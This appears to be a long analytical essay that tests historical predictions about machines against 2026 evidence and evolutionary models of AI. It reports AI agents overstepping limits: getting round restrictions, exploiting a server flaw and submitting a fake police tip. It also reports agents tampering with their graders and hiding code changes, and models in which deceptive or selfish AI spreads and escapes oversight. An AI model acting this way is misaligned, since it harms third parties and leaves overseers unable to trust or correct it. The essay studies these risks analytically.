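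Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar argument about drives. Natural selection has given animals an urge to stay alive, so a thirsty animal will travel far to find water. Heylighen argues that language models have no such urge, because they produce outputs for other people and get their goals from users' requests. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot is secretly trying to survive. But evolution can begin without drives, as it did with the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes. If some AI agents copied themselves more than others, for whatever reason, selection could act on the difference.

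### The exchange in *PNAS*

In July 2026 *PNAS* published a letter by Boudry, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but called their view of how close it was "overstated". He had already agreed with them, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the debate about AI risk needed more evolutionary thinking and less attention to human-level intelligence.

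Their best answer is that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. Developers can't yet predict a complex AI's behaviour from its weights, so they must judge it by how it acts in tests, which easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of revealing no such failures. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily.

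Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders chose dogs this way for thousands of years, judging them by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. But unlike a breeder who misjudges a single puppy, a company that misjudges a model may have millions of copies running before it finds out.

The authors also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle tends to count the risks of a new technology and overlook the harm of doing without it. He blames it for the resistance to nuclear power, which kept people burning fossil fuels, a more dangerous source of energy. His objection has force against a general halt to AI, but much less against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would sacrifice little and which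 he supports.

He expects feral AI will probably appear at some point, by accident or malice, but he predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI hunting the feral kind. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This argument is reasonable for an AI that depends on people's computers as a parasite depends on its host, but it applies less to a lineage that could maintain its own computers.

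### Half the uploads and few of the listeners

In recorded music, AI has produced far more variation than listeners have selected. In *AI Music Toggle Lets Users Filter Content*, the streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1–3% of streams. Software had made new songs very cheap to produce, but their spread still depended on listeners.

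Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so the platform is doing some of the selecting. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that people dislike AI music. A rival that recommended the tracks freely might get very different figures.

In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. If that rate still held when the tracks had 2% of all streams, genuine listening to them would account for as little as 0.3% of the total. Someone who can earn royalties from fake plays has a reason to keep uploading songs that nobody enjoys, at least until the platform detects the fraud. The songs would no longer need an audience, although people would still run the scheme.

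### When machines design their successors

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child agent is mostly its parent's code with some changes. A more capable AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself, and the usual mathematics of natural selection would then no longer apply. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) offers a replacement that treats the possible programs as a branching tree. In this model, people control a program's fitness, meaning how much computing power they give its descendants, but not which successors it designs.

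In this model, fitness need not rise. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. In the first generation A has three descendants and B has two, so a buyer who looked no further would pick A. In the fifth generation A still has three, while B has 32. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

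Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level any program in the tree can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only makes copies of itself. A good design can survive in its locked copies even if all its redesigned offspring are worse.

High fitness in programs is good for people only if people reward the right things. Suppose they give an honest program 10 units of computing power and an equally capable one 13 because it exaggerates its results. If the two start out equally common, the exaggerators will outnumber the honest programs by about 14 to one after ten generations. Harris shows more generally that if ability and deception both add to fitness, selection will increase both as far as it can. This is the Darwinian route to deception that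 Boudry found missing, and it works while people still control reproduction.

Harris suggests judging AI by objective tests instead of human opinion. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but an AI could still gain by exploiting a flaw in the test, as the agent that removed the markers did. Harris's model leaves out the possibility that programs communicate, merge or change their plans in response to what people do. It also assumes that deceptive programs are as good as other programs at designing capable successors, and nobody knows whether that is true.

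Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask how much faster design might be than selection. They imagine a population whose surroundings have suddenly changed, so that nearly everyone now behaves in a way that slows the population's growth. Only one member in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. They compare three modes of evolution by the number of generations it takes to remove 99% of the loss in growth:

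| Mode | How the others improve | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | They don't; the better-adapted line gradually replaces them | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation learns, closes 10% of the remaining gap and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Each generation also tries one new variant, which closes up to half of the gap before learning | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | As above, but it keeps the best of ten | 3.9 |

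If a generation lasted six months, the Darwinian population would need more than 70 years and the agent-directed one about three.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Much of the Darwinian delay comes from how rare the good behaviour is at the start, and making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. Lamarckian evolution is faster than natural selection only if learning is fast enough, which here means closing about 8% of the gap in each generation. At 1%, it would take 223 generations, longer than natural selection. The assumptions also give the agent-directed mode a generous advantage, since every variant it tries is an improvement, whereas real programmers, human or artificial, often make things worse.

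More variants always help in this model, though each adds less than the last. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, a system of about 10,000 agents found a solution in around 88 hours, then spent 17 more writing it in a computer-checkable form and verifying it. People had chosen the problem, and a false proof would have failed the check.

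Most goals are harder to check than a proof. When Lo and Zhao give the agents a mistaken target, the agents approach it as quickly as they would the right one, and they reach it sooner when they try more variants. Their measured performance improves throughout.

In the model, natural selection can eventually correct this error, because the few members that behave well multiply faster. But the correction is slow when the target is nearly right. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best behaviour is to choose one of two actions 60% of the time. If the evaluator aimed for 50%, the well-behaved minority would gain only about 2% a generation on the rest, and would need roughly 450 generations to become half of the population. The correction helps people only because the model assumes that the behaviour that spreads best is the one they want; if selfish AI systems spread best, natural selection would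 make selfishness more common.

### Signs that people have stopped choosing

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether an AI system can produce a line of descendants, as well as how capable it is. They would look for five properties: the system can start new copies of itself; it keeps changes to its instructions, memory or code; it can produce variants; something favours some variants over others; and it has access to the outside world. Developers would have to record which version descended from which, and would be barred from releasing an agent that could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

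These properties would show that an AI could evolve, but not who was steering, since a benchmark set by people counts as something that favours some variants. Evidence that selection had passed out of human hands would have to be more specific:

- AI systems keep making copies after the people who started them have stopped paying or tried to shut them down. A single successful copy would not be enough, because the line would have to last for many generations.
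- A variant becomes more common because it makes more copies, when no person or company preferred it. Investigators would need to compare it with its ancestors under the same conditions, and to rule out one user simply releasing thousands of copies.
- After people try to remove a population, its descendants are harder to remove than the ancestors were. Researchers could test this by using the same method on stored copies of the originals.
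- A behaviour spreads through successive models even though developers have been selecting against it. They would first have to check that their own tests were not rewarding it by mistake.
- AI systems choose the tests for their successors and decide which ones to run, and people can no longer overrule them.

Commenters on Boudry's second post brought up an incident in which, by their account, AI agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a confined test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Such an escape can do serious damage whether or not anything evolves. For natural selection to take over, the escaped agents would also have to produce descendants with heritable differences, and the ones that spread best would have to keep spreading after people had noticed them.

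## Whether machines' need of people protects people

In 1863 Butler argued that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people, as people depend on cattle and sheep. (Kaczynski feared the reverse, that people would be unable to do without machines.) But a farmer has a reason to feed his own cows because he gets their milk. If every farmer could milk every cow, each would do better by leaving the feeding to the others, even if they all needed milk. Machines that shared the benefits of human work might likewise each leave the care of people to the others.

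Competing lineages of AI could be in the position of those farmers. Suppose lineage A uses 10% of its resources to keep people healthy and lineage B uses none. Healthier people build more power stations and chip factories, which gives both lineages 20% more to grow with. A then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, each round, while B grows by a factor of 1.2. After 20 rounds, the ratio of B to A has risen about eightfold. Both lineages need people, but selection favours the one that does nothing for them. Selection would favour helping people only if the machines that did so gained a benefit that the others didn't share.

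### Repair after a shared failure

In his letter, Butler mentions one service that people could give to some machines and refuse to others, "setting them right when they are sick". Lo and Zhao (2026) build a model around this service in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

In the model, each copy of an AI system either provides a service to people, which somewhat reduces its own reproduction, or devotes all its resources to making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Each lineage passes on the proportion of its copies that help. Its copies also share weights, hardware or data centres, so one fault can affect all of them at once. After such a fault, people may choose to restore the copies that had helped them.

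Growth compounds, so a single disaster can cancel many good periods. A lineage of AIs grows fastest in normal times if none of them help people, but a shared failure may then wipe it out. Helpers slow the lineage's growth in normal times but allow part of it to survive the failure. A lineage with some helpers can therefore outgrow both one in which every AI helps and one in which none do, even if no AI foresees the failure or cares about people.

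The following is a simplified illustration, not Lo and Zhao's own example. Let f be the share of a lineage that helps people. In normal periods, which make up 90% of the total, the lineage grows by a factor of 2 − f. It doubles if no copies help and stays the same size if all of them do. In the other 10%, a shared failure strikes and people restore only the helpers, so the factor is f. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

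0.9 ln(2 − f) + 0.1 ln f

This is highest when 0.1/f = 0.9/(2 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Now suppose that non-helpers can restore a tenth of themselves without people. The factor after a failure becomes f + 0.1(1 − f), and the best f falls to 0.1. Once they can restore about 18% or more, the best f is zero. The table shows how many times larger a lineage becomes over ten periods, one of which includes a failure:

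| Share that helps | Non-helpers restore none of themselves | They restore a tenth | They restore a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (extinct) | 51 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 61 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 56 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, a lineage with no helpers still loses four-fifths of its copies in every failure. Human repair would benefit it greatly, but selection no longer favours behaviour that would lead people to provide it.

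Lo and Zhao show that the best share of helping is the chance of a failure divided by the cost of helping, provided that people restore only helpers, AI cannot restore itself, and helpers get no other reward. In their illustration, that is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The best share is therefore very small when failures are rare, and engineers who made AI systems more reliable would weaken the incentive to help.

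People can also reward helpers in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what helpers lose by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. Such rewards are probably the more important mechanism at present, because customers pay for AI services every day and seldom have to rescue a whole family of models. But customers may pay for things that harm other people, so payment supports kindness only when buyers reward kindness.

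### Telling helpers from the rest

People have to know which systems helped them. In the illustration, if they restore 90% of the helpers and mistakenly restore 10% of the others, the best share of helpers falls from 20% to about 9%. If they misjudge more than about 15% of each group, the best share falls to zero.

AI systems can make such mistakes more likely. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Harsher penalties may not solve this. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of copies. Really helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and pretending convincingly reduces it by 15%. If evaluators cut the growth of copies they judge unhelpful by 30%, the copies that really help grow fastest. With a 90% cut, the copies that pretend grow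 fastest, because honest copies lose too much when evaluators misjudge them.

Pea plants face a similar problem with the bacteria in their root nodules, which supply nitrogen in exchange for carbon. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave plants pairs of strains that differed in how much nitrogen they supplied. The plants penalised nodules that contained the poorer strain. When a nodule contained both a good strain and a useless one, they penalised the whole nodule. The useless strain gained little from sharing a nodule with a good one, so a host can protect itself without judging every individual. But the good strain suffered too, as a helpful AI might if people judged it by the company that ran it.

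Checking also takes effort, and people may stop doing it. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check which systems have helped while others restore systems at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, those who check spend the effort and get nothing extra, so they gradually disappear. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can last, but only once enough people do it to make helping worthwhile for the systems.

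The model treats checking as an inherited human trait that spreads over generations of 25 to 30 years, which is hard to believe. People can decide to check tomorrow, or pay an inspector to do it. Free riding remains a problem, though, because a company that skips the checks can benefit at once from its competitors' care. A law requiring every company to check would deal with this better than waiting for the trait to spread through inheritance.

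Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, found that cooperation between clover and its bacteria had deteriorated in plots fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years. They added soil from these plots and from unfertilised ones to pots of clover, which received no fertiliser. The clover's main bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil. In the plants' nodules, a genetic variant that makes the bacteria worse partners was more than 28 times as common. The two changes contributed about equally to the plants' loss of benefit. The clover corresponds to people here, so the experiment is a better parallel for people who stop needing helpful AI than for machines that stop needing repair.

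### Machines that need less repair

A lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of on helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection abruptly starts to favour a lineage that doesn't help at all once backups yield more restoration than helping does for the same resources.

An increase in the number of AI systems can have the same effect even if backups don't improve. If engineers can restore 1,000 systems after a failure, they can restore half of a population of 2,000 but only 0.05% of a population of two million. A system that helps people therefore has much less to gain from their gratitude in the larger population, while any ability it has to restore itself works as well as before.

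Even when selection favours some help, people may not get enough of it to survive. If each self-directed copy harms people as much as each helper benefits them, more than half the copies must help for AI to do more good than harm. In the illustration, selection favours only a fifth of them helping. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's effect also grows with the number of AI systems, so people can prosper while there are few and decline later.

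Chance can decide the outcome if people's capacity to repair AI grows with their population. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them the share of helpers reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In an unsuccessful run with only one early failure, AI grew too quickly and people died out.

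Dependence does protect people if AI cannot restore itself at all. As people decline, they can repair less, so each failure destroys more AI systems. With fewer systems left, AI does less harm, and people can recover. In the model, such an AI population cannot drive humanity to extinction, even if selection favours AI that helps people too little for them to flourish. This supports Butler's claim that the two sides' interests are connected, though people recover as rabbits do when foxes become scarce, rather than because AI is kind to them.

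### What need is worth in a bargain

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling how people and AI bargain over a stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most what their cooperation adds to its output. Suppose people need 10% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. A bargain can benefit both sides if the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, but not if it would lose only 5%. People could instead threaten to cause the AI losses, but the same threat matters less as the AI's output grows.

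Even an AI's complete dependence on people may not protect their standard of living. An AI with a strong bargaining position has to give them only enough to keep them working, which may be less than they had before. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can also make them compete, so its dependence protects only suppliers it cannot replace. American farmers and hauliers once depended on horses and mules, but the number of these animals fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

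Mohseni accepts that an AI would have no reason to harm people if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. The danger depends on the AI wanting land, energy or materials that people use.

Mohseni also considers competition among AI variants. Selfish variants spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share of resources that helpful variants give to people. Suppose helpful variants give people 10% of their resources, while monitors catch 20% of selfish variants and confiscate 60% of their resources. The expected penalty is then 12%, which is enough to stop selfish variants from spreading. But if the monitors come from the same AI population and selfish ones never report anyone, the expected penalty falls below 10% once selfish variants make up more than a sixth of the population.

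*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is more hopeful, predicting that mutual benefits let humans and AI coexist under a wider range of conditions and that governance can stabilise this coexistence, although too much would restrict development. But the strength of those benefits is an input to the paper's mathematical model, so the model cannot show whether competition would weaken them.

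### Assumptions that data could test

Nobody knows how often the failures in Lo and Zhao's model would happen. The model requires an event that eliminates every copy that nobody restores, so an ordinary outage doesn't count, and Lo and Zhao found no suitable record of such events. In 400,000 combinations of plausible values in which AI could not restore itself, selection favoured giving people enough help to survive in only 2.4%. When they added a reward in normal times worth 20% of a self-directed copy's output, the figure rose to 36.4%. When they instead made the ranges for failures, accuracy, cost and the help people need more favourable together, it rose to 99.7%. The spread in these percentages, which aren't forecasts, shows how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

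The case for a mixture also depends on copies in the same lineage acting independently, but copies of one model may well respond to the same situation in the same way. Suppose that in the illustration either all of a lineage's copies help in a given period or none do. Selection then favours always helping if non-helpers can restore fewer than one in 512 of themselves, and never helping if they can restore more. Researchers could test for independence by giving many copies of a model the same opportunity to help and counting how often they make the same choice.

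Selection may also be too slow to matter much in the near future. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems reproduce. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach the share of helpers that selection favours. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations. Developers can change a model much sooner, and might make it more helpful than selection would or give it the backups that end its need for people.

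Companies could collect some of the missing evidence when a fault disables a whole family of models. They would need to record how many copies returned to service, how many did so without human help, and whether people gave priority to those that had served them well. If engineers restored the most profitable systems first, systems would be rewarded for helping people only where profit and public benefit coincided. Mohseni also recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people. If that share fell while AI systems became more capable, people would be losing the protection that Butler expected them to have from being useful to machines.

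## Early predictions set against the record

Many of the older predictions can now be checked, although nobody has yet collected the evidence that would show how long AI will go on needing people. To judge a prediction fairly, we have to take it as its author wrote it and assess the outcome separately from the proposed mechanism, because a prediction can come true for reasons its author never thought of. We rate each prediction as borne out, partly borne out, not borne out or undecided, as of early December 2026.

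Few of the early writers gave dates. Butler wrote that the machines' supremacy was "simply a question of time", and an undated prediction like this can't be refuted, only unfulfilled so far. In 1960 Wiener passed on a dated forecast from some of his friends, who expected a machine to play master chess within 10 to 25 years. He declined to endorse it because he was no chess expert. The friends were right, since the program Belle reached a master's rating in 1983, about two years before their deadline. Moravec's forecast of robots with the abilities of mammals by 2020 was wrong, since no robot of that year could get about and look after itself as well as a mouse. The artificial organisms that Farmer and Belin predicted are not due until 2040 at the earliest.

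### Counting the misses

Old texts are easy to overrate because people reread the ones that seem to have come true and quote the passages that fit. A forum post that reprints Eliot's chapter, *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, calls it remarkable for its "prescience of current AI debates". In *Artificial Intelligence: George Eliot, Ernst Kapp, and the Projections of Character*, the literary scholar Helen Small argues more cautiously that Eliot foresaw the debate about AI better than she foresaw machine intelligence itself.

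In Eliot's chapter, Trost and the narrator argue about whether machines will always need people, and they could have the same argument today. The chapter's predictions about devices have been less accurate. The narrator expects that a microphone will soon pick up people's unspoken follies. Researchers have decoded some silent speech, but with brain scanners or electrodes instead of a microphone. Trost imagines somebody doing all of London's scavenging by pressing a brass button now and then, but London still employs people to collect its rubbish.

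Butler also got some things wrong in his letter. He thought clocks might go extinct once everyone had a watch, and they haven't. He also expected machines to surpass people in self-control, and wrote that "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them". Language models learn from human writing, and in case studies that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents altered records and hid changes to code. This behavior doesn't match Butler's description, whatever the models do or don't feel.

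| Prediction | Has it happened? | For the reason given? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler: people keep improving machines because it pays | Borne out | Yes |
| Turing: people teach a simple machine instead of programming an adult mind | Borne out | Yes, though the teaching is mostly automatic |
| Wiener: machines pursue a task further than people meant | Borne out | Partly |
| Wiener: people check machines too slowly | Borne out | Yes |
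| Wiener's friends: master chess by 1985 | Borne out | He reports no reason |
| Butler: machines make machines | Partly borne out | Partly |
| Butler, Kaczynski: people cannot give machines up | Partly borne out | Partly |
| Eliot, Čapek: mass unemployment | Not so far | – |
| Čapek: revolt | Not so far | – |
| Drexler: grey goo (a warning, not a forecast) | Not so far | – |
| Butler: clocks go extinct | Not so far | – |
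| Butler: machines have better self-control than people | Not borne out | – |
| Moravec: robots with the abilities of mammals by 2020 | Not borne out | – |
| Eliot: successors without consciousness | Undecided | – |
| Eliot, Wiener: human minds decline | Undecided | – |

The proportion of correct predictions in this table means very little, because anyone could change it by splitting a prediction in two or leaving out the one about clocks. Several of the predictions also come from fiction or satire, whose writers may not have expected them to come true.

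### Profit, overshooting and slow checking

The easiest claim to confirm is Butler's in *Erewhon* that people keep improving machines for profit because anyone who stops falls behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It also mentions companies that pushed harder, including Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Butler described a similar pressure, but he imagined it falling more on manufacturers than on employees.

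Wiener warned that a machine would pursue its set purpose beyond the point people had in mind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases. The company's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

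One case resembles the stories about magic that Wiener liked to tell. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached a site where the public can send the Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders. It made up a tip and submitted it, posing as somebody who might know about the case. Sending a tip is a good example of what people do on that site, but it is obviously not what anyone at Anthropic wanted.

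But these cases only partly fit Wiener's explanation. His war machine follows the rules of its game, but people wrote the rules badly. Claude sometimes had a reasonable task and a clear restriction, and it got around the restriction. Stating the goal better might not fix this failure to respect limits. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The report gives examples but no rate, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

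Wiener's point about slowness has held up well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them about the tip. Much stronger evidence comes from software, where a second programmer traditionally reviews each change before it is accepted. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

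The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. If the company made 100 changes a week at the start and 310 at the end, people went from reviewing 89 changes a week to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

This has happened at other companies too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes, so people had become less thorough with both. *Level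 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes developers who skip review or are too tired to do it properly. It also quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Wiener expected late checking to end in disaster, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were later reversed fell slightly. They warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and anything that makes code harder to maintain. Still, a large increase in bad code would probably have raised the share. One likely reason it didn't rise is that machines had started checking other machines' work. Automated review covered about 19% of changes at the beginning of the study and 84% at the end.

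Wiener compared slow supervision to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. He didn't consider that cars might brake by themselves, as many now do. Automatic code review is a similar remedy, and it works as long as the reviewing system doesn't miss the same errors as the system that wrote the code. It doesn't prevent another problem he predicted, that designers and operators would lose their understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions. When a developer approves a change without comment, the approval doesn't show whether they understood the change or even read it.

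### Work, revolt and successors

Eliot's narrator feared that machinery would throw the human race out of work, and Čapek worked out the wage at which it would happen. It hasn't happened yet. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a workforce of roughly 170 million.

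That count could be too high, if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that nobody advertised. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking. But no plausible correction would make these figures match the idle and dwindling humanity of Eliot's chapter. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction accounts for 319,000 more jobs than the earlier trend would have produced. Butler had complained that more people were "daily bound down as slaves to tend" the machines. The employment figures so far fit his account better than Eliot's, though the builders presumably don't share his objection.

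AI also threatens different work from what Trost expected. He looked forward to machines doing the unpleasant jobs and freeing minds for higher things. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, where people work largely with words and pictures. Jobs like refuse collection have been less threatened.

Machines have not united in revolt against people, as they do in Čapek's *R.U.R.* In the more serious security incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models took harmful actions while trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and none tried to coordinate with other agents. These incidents more closely resemble Wiener's warning about machines that cause harm while pursuing the goals people give them. Drexler's grey goo also remains hypothetical.

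Eliot's prediction of successors with no inner life cannot yet be judged. Machines have not replaced humanity, and even if they did, there is no agreed test for whether they were conscious. More capable machines won't settle the question by themselves, because Eliot's narrator expects the unconscious machines to produce speeches and discussions as elaborate as ours.

### The wrong reasons

Marshall and Eliot both relied on natural selection among machines that reproduce. *The Next Evolution* notes that von Neumann, Barricelli and Lionel Penrose also expected improvements to come from lucky mutations. Today's language models are instead trained by a program that compares a model's output with what it should have produced, calculates for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights together. With billions of weights, this is far faster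 than blind mutation, which would change some weights at random and keep the results that happened to be better.

AI systems can write software because engineers set out to build systems that could, not because code-writing machines left more offspring. People do select among finished models, when developers decide which to keep and customers decide which to buy. This is much nearer to Butler's letter, in which people select machines for their usefulness, than to the natural selection Eliot described. Turing's 1950 idea of a child machine came even closer to current practice. As he expected, the experimenter's judgement has mostly replaced natural selection, although people now write the test and have a program score the results.

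The cause of an unwelcome trait affects what people can do about it. If a model works around restrictions because its training rewarded finishing tasks, its developer can change the training. If the trait had instead spread because models with it multiplied faster in spite of their owners, retraining one model would achieve little.

### Machines that make machines

Butler wrote in 1863 that machinery was already "employed in begetting machinery", which was true of any good engineering works. He thought it would be a long time before machines did this without people. Whether they do so now depends on which part of the machine we look at.

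For software, the prediction is coming true quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in at least 17% of code changes at the 224 organisations it studied by the end of the study period. The real share must be higher, because the method detects only AI use that leaves a trace. Many of these organisations develop AI, so existing AI tools are helping to write new ones.

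A model also needs chips, buildings, cooling and electricity, and people still run the chip factories, build the data centres and mine the copper. *The Next Evolution* points out that the large self-reproducing machines of early fiction have not appeared. In von Neumann's terms, AI now writes a growing part of the description, while people and their factories are still the builder. If software made up a fifth of the human work in a new AI system and everything it runs on, an AI that wrote 90% of the software would have taken over only 18% of the work.

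This could change if AI learned to run factories as well as it writes code, but its success with software is weak evidence that it will. A program can test code thousands of times in an hour at almost no cost, while a mistake in a chip factory can ruin weeks of production. It is therefore fair to say that Butler's prediction has been partly borne out. Machines have gone furthest in drawing up plans for other machines, the part he would have found most surprising.

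### Dependence that is hard to undo

It is harder to judge whether people could still give machines up, because hardly anyone tries. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted them because they were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

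If that is right, it supports the claim that people come to depend on useful machines through many small, sensible decisions. But the report argues for restrictions, which is a motive for making the problem sound urgent. It also concerns switching from one supplier's AI to another's, not doing without AI. A hospital that cannot easily change its electricity company depends on that company, but this doesn't show whether the hospital could manage without electricity.

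At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer was producing nearly twice as many changes with AI as before, so giving it up might cut output roughly in half. That would hurt the company, and perhaps put it out of business if its competitors kept using AI, but it would be far less severe than what Kaczynski predicted, which was that switching off the machines would amount to suicide. Companies can also still restrict what a machine is free to do. After finding the unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

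Kaczynski thought people would never hand over power deliberately. In the same month as the House report, a public argument broke out over whether they should. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, let superintelligent AI make its decisions. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI publicly supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

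The debate counts against Kaczynski in one respect, since people are discussing the question before it is too late to choose. But Amodei's distinction doesn't rebut Kaczynski's prediction that people would lose control by delegating one task after another. The falling rate of human code review is a small example. A third of that company's changes go in without any person reading them, and no one there seems to have decided that this should happen.

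### Whether minds decline

Eliot's narrator predicted that most people would become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" once machines did everything, and Wiener thought that people who left their thinking to machines would stop learning. Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 are about as near to a test as there is, and they disagree:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). That would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most.
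- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, pupils who used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor made small gains, much like those of pupils who used it without one. Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, found that pupils seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, as Liu and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026). That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

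Supervision may explain the difference. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the sessions, while students who are only given access to a tutor can let it do the work. This fits Wiener, who blamed laziness rather than the machine. But the trials also differed in country, age, subject and kind of test, so supervision is only one possible explanation.

These studies measured how well students learned something new over weeks or months. None of them tests Eliot's prediction, in which the narrator describes what happens to whole populations that have had no need to think for generations. Trials with schoolchildren also can't detect whether adults who already know how to write or program lose the skill through disuse. A better study would compare people who had used AI for years with similar people who hadn't, giving both groups the same work to do without it. Such a study gets harder to run every year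 because fewer people qualify for the second group.
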